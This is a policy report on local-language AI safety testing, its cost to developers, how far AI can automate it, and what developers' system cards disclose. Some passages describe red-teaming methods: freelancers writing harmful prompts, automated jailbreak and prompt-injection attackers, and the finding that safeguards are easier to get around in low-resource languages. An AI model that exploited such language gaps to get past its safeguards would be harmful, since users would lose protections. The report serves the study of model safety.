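# Does developers' own multilingual red-teaming make developing-country AI evaluators redundant?

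## What is local-language safety testing, and why might governments lose their place in it?

Developers of leading AI models, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, train their models to refuse dangerous requests and to answer carefully on subjects such as medicine. Testers check whether this training works by deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful or forbidden output, a practice called red-teaming. Local-language safety testing checks a model's safeguards in the languages and cultural settings where people use it.

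Local-language safety testing is a separate task because safeguards carry over unevenly from one language to another. Models learn from text, and far more text exists in English than in Swahili or Quechua. A low-resource language is one with little digital text to train on, however many people speak it. In November 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the subject. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages. In some low-resource languages, users can also get around a model's protections more easily.

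Some failures happen even when the user means no harm. In English, "my waters have broken" means that labour has begun, and a model should tell the user to get medical help. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), a record of a February 2026 event in India, includes a warning from Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation that the equivalent phrase in local languages can translate word for word as "thrown away water". A model that takes the words literally can miss a medical emergency. Similarly, Swahili speakers count the hours from about dawn, so *saa mbili asubuhi*, literally "two o'clock in the morning", means eight a.m. A model that translated the phrase literally could give a patient the wrong time for a dose of medicine, and a test in English would not reveal the error.

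Translating the English test into Swahili does not fix this, because its writers had English problems in mind. Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* cites a Microsoft Research mapping of multilingual tests. Many languages with millions of users appear in only one benchmark (a standard set of test questions), and the questions often miss terms and situations that speakers know well. Someone who speaks the language and knows the setting has to write the questions or read the answers. The rest of this report is about who that person works for.

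### State evaluators and the International Network

Governments began testing AI because of a different worry, the dangers of the most capable models. The British government set up the first state evaluator, a government-backed body that tests AI models, around its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) recounts that until then companies had only briefed officials on possible risks. At Bletchley the companies present committed to independent testing of their latest models. The United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the EU soon had such bodies too, most of them called "AI safety institutes".

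Few AI safety institutes have legal force. A comparison by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, summarized in Iyer's *From Safety to Innovation* (2024), found that the British, American and Japanese institutes all sit inside government, recruit technical experts, focus on safety and have very little regulatory authority. The EU's AI Office is the exception, because it also enforces the EU's AI Act. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on the labs' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

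The International Network connects these bodies. Ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and none of the ten was a developing country. When the Network launched in San Francisco that November, Kenya had joined, and Germany and Italy were no longer included. The other members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

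In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. Members have since finished a first guide to good practice for outside evaluators, and they have run a joint language test, covered in a later section. The membership had not changed when they met in Seoul in mid-2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

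### Which developing countries have a place

Singapore and South Korea are rich countries, which leaves Kenya as the Network's only developing member. Kenya's seat does not prove that it has an AI safety institute, because the launch statement, reproduced in Kenya Daily Monitor's *Kenya Leads Africa's Participation in The International AI Safety Network Launch* (2024), describes the members as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices". Kenya's representative was Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy for technology, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*.

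*The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, reviews Kenya's national AI strategy of March 2025, a draft policy, an AI bill and the Cabinet committee formed in June 2026. These steer, coordinate or legislate, but none is a body that tests models. Kenya may have government staff who test models, but evidence of a dedicated institute is missing.

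India is nearly the reverse case, with an institute but no seat. The Indian government launched an AI Safety Institute in January 2025. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, called it the first in the Global Majority, a term for the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific outside the rich world. It is less clear what the institute does. In February 2026 Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, listed a centre at IIT Madras, Microsoft Research, the British institute and the OECD as places already working on multilingual testing, but did not mention India's own institute.

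On 1 October 2026, Hindustan Times published an opinion piece titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), although India had launched one twenty months earlier. A week later, Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reported that the Mission's chief operating officer had called for wider consultation on safety rules, and that Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, had complained that India lacks its own benchmarks. It is therefore doubtful how much testing India's state evaluator does.

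Other developing countries may have offices that qualify as institutes, though Kenya and India have the best-documented claims. China also has safety bodies, but it builds leading models itself and does not need language tests to gain influence. Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, said at the February event that many countries of the Global South were unlikely to have their own institutes in the near term. Only a small number of governments could therefore lose a place in testing, while a larger number hope to gain one.

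### The hoped-for bargain

The hope is that a country contributes tests that others cannot easily run, and in return gains access to models and computing power, training for its staff, and a say in the rules.

Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* reports that African panellists at a 2026 roundtable wanted access to models for evaluation and research, and safety institutes of their own. In September 2026, governments at the UN General Assembly called for a larger role in shaping AI rules and wider access to AI capacity. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Pakistan's warning that slowing the most advanced AI "must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

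Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in November that many countries lack the capacity to test models developed elsewhere. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) also reports his figures for computer security incident response teams, with 500 in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. Three days later, participants at that summit in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of AI processors, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

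The contribution half of the bargain also has advocates. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* argued in December 2024 that an Indian institute could act as a bridge between developed and developing nations. The UN panel's brief gave the idea official support. At the Barbados summit, Secretary-General António Guterres cited the panel's writing on the value of countries testing AI in their own languages, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Some state evaluators in richer countries are interested too. *Building Safer AI for All Languages* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026) brings together staff of South Korea's institute and the UN Development Programme on behalf of more than 1.2 billion people whose languages AI developers have served poorly.

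But hardly any of these people describe a trade. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, arguing that countries' ability to manage AI risks is deeply unequal, and a poor country would qualify for such help whether or not it had anything to trade. The idea of a bargain comes from combining the two halves. It matters most to a government that expects aid to run short and wants something to offer in return.

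### The worry, as an argument

To commoditize a service is to make it so standard and easy to buy that its supplier has no bargaining power. The worry is that local-language testing is going this way. In steps:

1. What a developing country can offer to international AI testing is native-speaker testing in its own languages and settings.
2. Developers can buy the same labour cheaply. They can pay contractors, meaning native speakers whom they hire directly or through a data-work company, or they can use an AI model for part of the job.
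3. A service that is cheap and easy to buy earns its supplier no bargaining power.
4. So the country gains little access, training or voice by offering it.

This argument has no well-known advocate, and none of the officials and researchers above has made it. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, instead asked at the February event how anyone could extend careful, community-led testing across thousands of languages and keep it going. The argument is still worth examining because each step is plausible by itself, and because a government about to spend scarce money on a testing body should know whether it holds.

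The phrase "the same labour" covers work that yields at least three different products. The field has no settled names for them, so this report calls them findings, judgements and assurances. A finding is a failure that a tester has found. For example, someone typed the phrase about broken waters in a local language, and the model's answer had nothing to do with childbirth. A judgement is a ruling that the failure is harmful in this place, for instance because pregnant women there turn to a chatbot when the clinic is a day's walk away. An assurance is a statement that outsiders can rely on, such as a health ministry telling its hospitals whether a system is fit to use.

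Partnership on AI's *Closing the assurance divide* (2026) uses "assurance" more broadly, to mean the whole process of assessing whether a system is trustworthy and communicating the result. It also classifies this work by who does it: the developer, a firm under contract to the developer, or an independent organization. The narrower sense is more useful here because it keeps assurances separate from findings, where the worry about redundancy is strongest. A good finding is just as true when a contractor makes it, and the developer can check it by typing the phrase again, whereas judgements and assurances depend much more on who gives them.

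### Where the replies strike

Governments and their supporters have several answers, aimed at different parts of the argument.

One objection is that developers cannot buy local-language safety testing for all the languages that need it. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, put the number of documented African languages at over 2,000, of which Masakhane works on 50. If testing is hard to buy at that scale, the claim that it is cheap fails for most of these languages. But coverage may be thin either because developers find testing too expensive or because they don't much want it. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant leaned towards the second explanation at the same event, saying "there is no penalty of not being safe". If developers don't want the testing, its suppliers earn no more than they would if it were cheap. Developers did sign voluntary commitments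 on multilingual testing at the New Delhi summit, so there is some demand.

One argument for keeping government evaluators accepts that developers can hire local-language testers cheaply, but holds that those testers are no substitute for independent ones. Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them* describes a 2026 report in which the UN's scientific panel observed that the companies under evaluation largely design the methods, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. A contractor reports findings to the developer, who decides whether to tell anyone else. On this view, a developer can pay for findings, but outsiders would not believe an assurance about the developer that it had paid for itself.

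A country can offer legitimacy and knowledge of local harm as well as native-speaker testing, and this counts against the argument's first step, that such testing is all it has to offer. Companies can hire local contractors who know the language and customs, but they cannot buy the standing to decide on the public's behalf that an answer is unacceptable there. This only partly protects governments. Aneja argued for independent civil society groups, which are close enough to people using AI to see risks that laboratory tests miss, and these groups compete with state evaluators for the same role.

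Regulatory leverage, a government's power to make a company act by threatening fines, orders or loss of its market, counts against the last step of this argument. A country might give its tests away and still have other sources of bargaining power. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, took this view at the November summit. Asked whether a government should be able to cut off access to a developer's models in an emergency, she replied that this "has to be a condition of the sale". If bargaining power comes from there, developers listen to a country because of its customers and laws, and the use of testing is to help its regulators decide what to demand.

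A last reply to this worry is that the customers are the Network's member governments rather than developers. These governments want methods and results that they can compare with one another, and a British or South Korean institute gets no independent evidence from a developer's private contractors. But the institute could hire its own Swahili speakers in London or Seoul, in which case the price of a native speaker's time would matter to Kenya after all.

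## How cheaply can a developer buy or automate this testing?

A government's tests would give it no bargaining power over a developer that could get findings of about the same quality for a negligible price. Developers also start with some advantages, since they can test a model before its release, run thousands of prompts without anyone's permission, and retrain the model on the prompts it fails on. They may hire the same Swahili speakers that a Kenyan institute would have hired. If AI models can write the prompts and grade the answers, a developer hardly needs the speakers.

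That is the strongest form of the worry. How justified it is depends on what native speakers earn and how much of their work AI can do.

### The contractor route

Developers can buy this labour through data-work companies, which find freelancers online, assign them tasks and pay them. One is Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, whose clients include OpenAI and Microsoft, according to AFP. The entry requirements are light. The main requirement in *Fluent in Malay?*, Outlier's advertisement for people in Malaysia, is the ability to read, write and evaluate text fluently in Malay. Freelancers work from home, most of them for five to ten hours a week.

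Some freelancers write the prompts. Best of AI's *Docs show how freelancers test AI by creating 'harmful' prompts* (2025) summarizes a Business Insider report on leaked documents about this work at Outlier and Scale AI. Freelancers wrote prompts on suicide, abuse and terrorism to find where models fail. Their instructions encouraged creativity but banned some material, particularly child sexual abuse. The companies offered wellness support, but freelancers could not opt out of an assigned subject. In a local-language project, freelancers would do the same job in Telugu or Swahili, with local names, slang and events.

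Others grade the model's answers, usually against a written policy. *Anecdoctoring* (Cuevas, Dash and colleagues, 2025), a study of disinformation tests in India and the United States, used a five-point scale. A score of 1 or 2 meant the model had refused, 3 meant the answer was unobjectionable, and 4 or 5 meant the answer probably or definitely broke the developer's rules.

Checking quality is harder. A manager can give every answer to two graders and check where they disagree, which catches carelessness but doesn't prove that the graders are who they say they are. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* posed as a man called Bartolome and dealt with a middleman who opened Outlier accounts with European phone numbers and identity papers. The middleman claimed to get ten false accounts a day ready for work, and the chat group where he found Bartolome had about 1,000 members.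 A developer that pays for a Finnish speaker might therefore get somebody elsewhere using a translation program. Trusted speakers could re-grade a sample, but someone would have to find them first.

### What the work costs

Suppose a developer wants to test two models in ten languages, with 700 prompts in each language. That is 7,000 prompts, an ordinary size for a safety dataset. In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 papers and found that safety datasets most often had between 1,000 and 10,000 examples.

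The 7,000 prompts produce 14,000 answers from the two models. If two graders each spend three minutes on every answer, grading takes 1,400 hours. If 6,000 of the prompts are new and each takes ten minutes to write, writing them takes another 1,000 hours. At an assumed $20 an hour, the 2,400 hours cost $48,000. Four speakers of each language, each working ten hours a week, would finish in six weeks.

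Many native speakers get far less than $20 an hour. For speakers of Telugu, one of India's largest languages, CrowdGen's *Earn USD $2 per hour remotely* offers about $2 an hour for labelling recordings, and a Welo Data listing on the job site Jobera offers about $2.40 for checking advertisements. Those jobs are simpler than red-teaming. In March 2025 the data company LXT offered $3.50 to Telugu speakers with experience of writing prompts (Remotive, *Telugu Speaking Speech Rater @LXT*, 2025), and its competitor Invisible offered Telugu speakers $6 to $10 for training an AI (Remotive, *Telugu AI Data Trainer @Invisible Agency*, 2025). Outlier's top rate is $7.50 for Telugu (*Bring Your Voice to AI Training*) and Gujarati (*Fluent in Gujarati?*), and $11 for Malay.

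AFP reported much higher pay at Outlier, $30 to $50 an hour for a group of listings that included Malay. Those listings may have been for more senior roles or open to people in richer countries, so the company's own lower figure is a safer guide to what a speaker in Malaysia earns.

Good current figures for Kenya are harder to find. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reported on the people who helped make ChatGPT less toxic. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, March 2026) described Kenyan data workers as still underpaid and covered the Data Labelers Association's campaign for better pay.

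Speakers who live in the United States cost several times more. Meta offered contractors there up to $55 an hour to develop Hindi chatbots, according to DT Next's *Meta hiring US-based contractors to build Hindi AI chatbots*, though the job was to create chatbot characters, not test them. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks the job boards of data-work companies, gives a median advertised rate of $90 an hour for red-teaming roles open to US residents in the four weeks to 4 December 2026. Medians at individual companies ran from $50 to $150. These figures cover red-teaming in general, so they are more an upper limit on the price of ordinary language work than an estimate of it.

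| Work advertised | Hourly pay | 2,400 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling Telugu recordings (CrowdGen) | about $2 | $4,800 |
| Rating Telugu, with prompt-writing experience (Remotive) | $3.50 | $8,400 |
| AI training in Telugu or Gujarati (Outlier) | up to $7.50 | $18,000 |
| AI training in Malay (Outlier) | up to $11 | $26,400 |
| Assumed rate | $20 | $48,000 |
| Developing Hindi chatbots in the US (DT Next) | up to $55 | $132,000 |
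| Red-teaming, roles open to US residents (AITraining.jobs) | $90 (median) | $216,000 |

Workers often earn less than the advertised rate because platforms don't pay for all their time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a 2022 study in which platform workers in the Global South spent 22.7 hours a week on the job and were paid for 14.8. At that ratio, an advertised $7.50 an hour works out to about $4.90. But the developer pays more than the wage, since the data-work company has to cover its own costs and profit. If the company charged three times what it paid its workers, the bill at Outlier's Telugu rate would rise from $18,000 to $54,000. The developer would also need some of its own staff to write the guidelines and settle disputes between graders.

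These costs are small compared with what developers already spend on testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 "A100e GPU hours" of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. One such hour is the work that an Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, does in an hour. OpenAI did not give a price, but at an assumed $1 to $2 an hour the computing would cost between $700,000 and $1.4 million. The $48,000 language test would cost 3 to 7 per cent of that, and even the $216,000 version would cost less than a third of the lower estimate. OpenAI also had human experts and outside groups do testing.

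OpenAI spent that million dollars of computing on universal jailbreaks, and it launched GPT-5.6 with special safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a single failure could be catastrophic. The spending therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would pay $48,000 to test in Telugu. Even so, it shows that price is a poor reason for a developer to skip that test.

Low prices help governments too. A country that cannot build a leading model can still afford $18,000 to run such a test for its own purposes. But it can't easily trade the results for something worth much more than that.

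### Replacing the contractors with AI

Contractors may be too expensive, but a developer can have AI write the prompts, translate them and grade the answers. Researchers have tried all three.

One shortcut is to translate existing English tests. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that many studies build their non-English tests entirely by machine translation from English. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, warn that translation systems can add toxic content or hide toxic content that was in the original. Even when the translation is accurate, a prompt about America still tests how the model handles American subjects.

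Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tried to fix this without native-speaker testers. They took 200 harmful English prompts from an existing benchmark, had one AI model translate them and swap in local groups, institutions and events, and used other models to check the results. They also made harmless look-alikes to catch models that refuse too much. This produced 216,486 prompts in 60 languages. At ten minutes each, people would need about 36,000 hours to write them, which would cost roughly $270,000 at Outlier's Telugu rate. That comparison overstates the savings from automation, because many of the prompts are variations on one another and nobody would pay a person to write them all.

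The prompts did expose unsafe behaviour. Olmo, a model that anyone can download, gave unsafe answers to none of the original English prompts but to 13.7 per cent of the translated ones. Llama did worse in English. Adding local detail did not draw unsafe answers more often overall, but it changed which requests drew them. When Neuwinger and colleagues kept the wording fixed and changed only the names, fewer than half of the requests that drew an unsafe answer in either version did so in both. A developer that only translates its prompts will miss some of those failures, but software can add the local detail, as it did here.

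Speakers with safety expertise rated the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit. These scores are high, but the check covered only 11 of the 60 languages, with one or two people for each. The ratings are good evidence that AI can write passable test prompts in many languages, but weak evidence about any particular low-resource language.

#### Tests made from local fact-checks

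Cuevas and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft Research, took local knowledge from journalists instead. They collected 9,815 fact-checking articles that debunked false claims, published from 2022 to 2024 by Indian outlets in English and Hindi and by American outlets in English and Spanish. Software grouped related claims into 501 narratives, such as a run of stories blaming celebrity deaths on Covid vaccines. For each narrative, an AI model drew up a map of the people, places and events involved and the links between them. A second step used the map to write a test prompt asking for a social media post that would spread the falsehood. A team member who knew the language and the place then read every prompt.

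The team tried the prompts on four models. GPT-4o complied with 88 to 95 per cent of them, depending on the language and country, and the smallest Llama model complied with 18 to 39 per cent. Compliance also depended on the method. GPT-4o complied with 69 per cent of prompts built from a single false claim and 90 per cent of those built with the full procedure. All four models date from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models would respond.

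The evidence on local content has held up better. None of the five people mentioned most often in the Indian narratives were among the top five in the American ones. The models' refusals in the American tests mostly concerned public health, while those in the Indian tests mostly concerned religious and ethnic conflict and prominent politicians.

The low cost of this testing is discouraging for a government that hopes to trade on local knowledge. Cuevas and colleagues paid the fact-checkers nothing because the fact-checks were public, and they added their code to a free red-teaming toolkit. They think the method could extend to the more than 70 countries that have fact-checking data. But it still needs local people. Fact-checkers had to decide which claims were false, and researchers who knew the country had to read the results. Someone therefore has to keep paying for fact-checking, and Cuevas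 and colleagues argue for steady funding for it.

Developers are also automating attacks for other purposes. OpenAI has trained a model, GPT-Red, that learns new attacks by practising against other models. It is strongest at prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that a model reads, such as a web page. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports new rounds of testing with its latest automated attackers. A company with such tools could presumably use them to test its models in Hindi or Swahili.

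#### AI judges

Grading takes more than half of the hours in the worked example, so using an AI judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) would save the most money. The evidence on AI judges is mixed.

Cuevas and colleagues compared their AI judge with human reviewers on 200 answers, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.96 for the American answers and 0.65 for the Indian ones. The Indian figure was lower because one of the two reviewers was reluctant to call an answer a violation, while the other agreed with the AI judge every time. The team took this as support for the judge. It can also mean that two people who know India disagreed about what counts as a violation, and that the AI judge happened to match one of them. A developer that relied on the judge alone would get a score that didn't show this disagreement.

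The languages in that study have plenty of text for models to learn from. Dan and colleagues report that AI graders are often poorly calibrated (their confidence doesn't match their accuracy) and that their judgements of harm don't always fit the culture. Neuwinger and colleagues found this kind of error in their own data. Their human raters agreed with 91 per cent of the "harmful" labels on prompts, but with only 65 per cent of the "harmless" ones. If a model refuses a prompt wrongly labelled harmless, the test counts the refusal as a mistake, though it may have been right to refuse. The International Network's joint language test, covered in a later section, also measured how often an AI judge was wrong.

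Current tools therefore need only a few people to check them. Suppose that AI writes the 6,000 new prompts and grades all 14,000 answers. Native speakers spend a minute reading each prompt, and two of them re-grade a tenth of the answers, the same share that Cuevas and colleagues checked. Reading takes 100 hours and re-grading takes 140, for a total of 240 hours, a tenth of the original job. This costs $4,800 at $20 an hour, or $1,800 at Outlier's Telugu rate. Running the AI models adds little to the cost for a few thousand short prompts. At this price, the contractors have less bargaining power than the governments.

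### Where cheapness ends

These figures are for languages such as Telugu and Malay, which have tens of millions of speakers, many of them online. Rarer languages are harder to test in. The safety datasets that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed covered 111 languages, but only 7.7 per cent of the datasets included any language from the group with virtually no digital text. Models write and grade badly in languages that barely appear in their training data. A developer may also find no fact-checking outlet to draw on and no freelancers already signed up with a data-work company.

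The hourly wage might still be low in such a place. The expense lies in finding people who can do the job, training them, paying them and checking that they are who they claim to be. Neuwinger and colleagues cite the slow, costly recruitment of native speakers for such sensitive work as a reason to automate. If setting up a team in a new language cost $20,000 (a guess) before anyone wrote a prompt, ten languages would cost $200,000 and a thousand would cost $20 million. A thousand is only half the number of documented African languages, and $20 million is the first sum in this section large enough that a developer would have to think about it. A government that already employs teachers, nurses or broadcasters in those languages has paid much of the set-up cost.

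Expertise is the other limit. Some answers are dangerous only if they are technically right, and an ordinary speaker cannot tell whether instructions for making a poison would work. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, reports in *AI Trainer Salary* that expert-level AI training work pays $75 to $200 an hour on average. It attributes these rates to a shortage of experts. AITraining.jobs found median pay of $180 an hour for medicine and nursing at one company and $37 at another, so the price of expertise remains uncertain.

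Even so, the cost would be manageable. Hiring one expert in each of ten languages, for 40 hours each at $200 an hour, would cost $80,000. But the right people may not be available to hire. A developer would need, for example, a virologist who grew up speaking Hausa and is willing to freelance for an AI company. There may be only a handful of such people, and they most likely work for universities, public-health laboratories or defence ministries.

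A developer can get round this by translating the Hausa answer into English and asking an English-speaking expert whether the method would work, since the chemistry of a poison is the same in every language. Translation errors would spoil some of these checks, but probably not most. The bilingual expert is hard to replace mainly where the danger is local, for example when an answer depends on a pesticide that farmers know only by a local name.

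## How much of it do developers do, and what do they miss?

Testing in ten languages would cost a developer less than one engineer's yearly pay. The best public evidence of whether developers do it is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and their results. A developer may test in more languages than its system card reports.

### What developers report

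The fullest account is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September. Anthropic's main safety test gives the model single harmful requests in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The requests cover 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy, and the score is the share of answers that give no help with the harm. A companion test in the same languages measures how often the model wrongly refuses harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

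Anthropic tests ability in many more languages. The GMMLU benchmark has exam-style questions in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and Fable 5.1 got 94 per cent of them right on average. On MILU, which covers English and ten Indian languages, it scored 93 per cent. So Anthropic has evidence that Fable 5.1 can answer exam questions in Yoruba, but its main safety test doesn't measure whether the model refuses dangerous requests in that language.

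OpenAI gives less detail about languages. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't name any languages in its descriptions of the main content-safety and jailbreak tests. One set of tests uses difficult conversations drawn from real use. Some of these are probably not in English, since ChatGPT has users all over the world, but readers can't tell which languages they are in or whether the model does worse in some of them. The card also reports results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations in several languages written with doctors from many countries, but the scores it gives are overall averages.

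| Test | Languages named | Who supplied the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1: single requests, harmful and harmless | 7 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1: long conversations | none | Anthropic's policy experts, with another Claude model playing the user |
| Claude Fable 5.1: exam questions (GMMLU) | 42 | public benchmark |
| Claude Fable 5.1: Indian knowledge (MILU) | 11 | public benchmark |
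| GPT-6 Astra: difficult conversations | none | OpenAI, from real use |
| GPT-6 Astra: jailbreaks | none | attacker models, including GPT-Red |
| GPT-6 Astra: instructions hidden in text that the model reads | none | OpenAI and Gray Swan, a security company |

EU law requires OpenAI to publish a summary of its training data, which has an entry for language. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the data as multilingual, "with strong English coverage". OpenAI therefore tells the public more about the languages in Astra's training data than about those in its safety tests.

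Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro reported the model's multilingual safety score only as a change from the previous model. It did not name the languages, so readers could not tell whether they included Swahili.

Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, released on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each of the company's cards, found no meaningful change in the opening section, where Anthropic had described its testers in September (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

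### Who does the testing

Anthropic runs most of its evaluations in-house. It also hires crowd workers through data-work platforms for tasks that include safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Its short description of these workers doesn't mention their countries or languages, so it is unclear whether some of them regularly red-team Claude in languages such as Swahili or all of them work in English.

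The outside testers focus on other dangers. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts against Fable 5.1 to see whether it would help with cyberattacks, and Gray Swan tested it for the same thing with an automated attacker. State evaluators do similar work. In July, the British AI Security Institute tested another model, Claude Opus 5, for hacking skills and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

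These choices make sense if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, because a model that can break into a power company is dangerous in every country. But they leave local-language safety testing almost entirely to the developer's own staff and contractors.

### What seven languages leave out

Anthropic's seven languages use six writing systems and include Korean but not Spanish or Portuguese, which have far more speakers. If Anthropic had chosen by market size or number of speakers, Spanish would surely be there. The list looks more like a sample designed to test whether safety training carries over from English to very different languages. That is a sensible test, but it can't show that the model is safe for any public outside the sample.

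The sample also contains no low-resource languages, to which safety training is least likely to carry over. Hindi, Arabic and French are useful to many people in developing countries, but all seven languages in the sample have plenty of digital text.

An older experiment shows how much a missing language can matter. In 2024, Wenxuan Wang and colleagues published safety scores out of 100 for several chatbots in ten languages. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reprinted the scores and added each model's worst result. ChatGPT scored 99.0 in English and 62.6 in Bengali, a language with more than 200 million speakers. The experiment included six of Anthropic's seven languages, all but Korean. If Wang and colleagues had tested ChatGPT in those six alone, its average would have been 89.5 and its lowest score 81.7, in Hindi, and they would have missed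 the problem in Bengali.

Developers have replaced those chatbots several times since, so the scores don't show how Claude or ChatGPT handles Bengali today. The arithmetic still applies to any test that samples a few languages.

An average can also hide a bad result in a language the developer tested. Vicuna, an early open model, averaged 69.3 in the same experiment but scored 18.4 in Bengali. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2, but its worst score was lower. Yong and colleagues therefore want developers to publish the worst language's score next to the average. Anthropic's main results give a single figure for all seven languages. That probably hides little for these seven, because *Section 8*, an outside summary of the appendix to Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences among the seven languages tested then.

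#### Long conversations

The seven-language tests are also the easier ones. Each consists of one request and one answer, and Fable 5.1 did not help with the harm in 94.67 per cent of cases. In Anthropic's harder test, another AI model plays a user who leads Claude towards harm over many messages. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout only 60 per cent of these conversations about suicide and self-harm, with a margin of error of 14 points.

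In its account of the long-conversation tests, Anthropic doesn't say which languages it used. If the tests were all in English, the company has little evidence about what happens when someone in distress talks to a chatbot for an hour in Amharic, which is the situation that should worry a health ministry most. A model that struggles with long conversations and also knows the language less well could do worse than either weakness alone would suggest, though this is a guess until somebody tests it.

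#### Chatbots that other companies build

All these scores come from the model on its own. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, Anthropic gives Claude extra written safety instructions. With those instructions, the score on single harmful requests rose from 94.67 to 99.53 per cent, and the score on long conversations about suicide and self-harm rose from 60 to 94 per cent.

But many people in developing countries may use Claude through another firm's product, such as a clinic's chatbot or a farming advice line. That firm connects to the model directly and writes its own instructions. Anthropic encourages such firms to include safety instructions but doesn't control how well a small company in Lusaka does this. Anthropic also ran its tests without the filters and monitoring it applies in real use, so users should see lower failure rates than the tests found, both in Anthropic's own products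 and in other firms'. A local tester who tries the clinic's chatbot as patients use it could still learn something that Anthropic's own tests can't show.

### How common multilingual safety work is

Anthropic may be unusually thorough. Yong and colleagues looked at the leading models on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. Of the 24 models with a published technical report, 20 supported many languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming.

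The count is from the first half of 2025, and it counts models rather than companies, so a company with several models is counted several times. It also covers only what developers report, which may lag behind what they do. It is hard to tell from newer cards whether the share has risen. Anthropic now publishes a seven-language test result, but a test is not safety training, and OpenAI's published account of its main safety tests for GPT-6 Astra would not clearly qualify for the count.

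Academic researchers don't fill the gap. Yong and colleagues also read nearly 300 papers published at the main language technology conferences from 2020 to 2024 and sorted those on AI safety by language. English-only papers outnumbered papers covering other languages by five in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Even Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Researchers mostly studied languages such as Swahili and Telugu in large batches, and Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. A paper that broad can report a score for Afrikaans but has no room to explain it.

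The search picked up only papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, so it missed some work on toxic language, but not enough to explain a tenfold gap.

#### The New Delhi commitment

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, developers made a voluntary commitment to strengthen multilingual and contextual evaluations, which test models in different languages and in the settings where people use them. No law enforces this commitment, so a company that does nothing risks only embarrassment.

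A company can also keep this promise without doing any safety testing, because exam questions in 42 languages count as a multilingual evaluation. It could double the number of languages in its ability tests and report this as progress without changing its safety tests.

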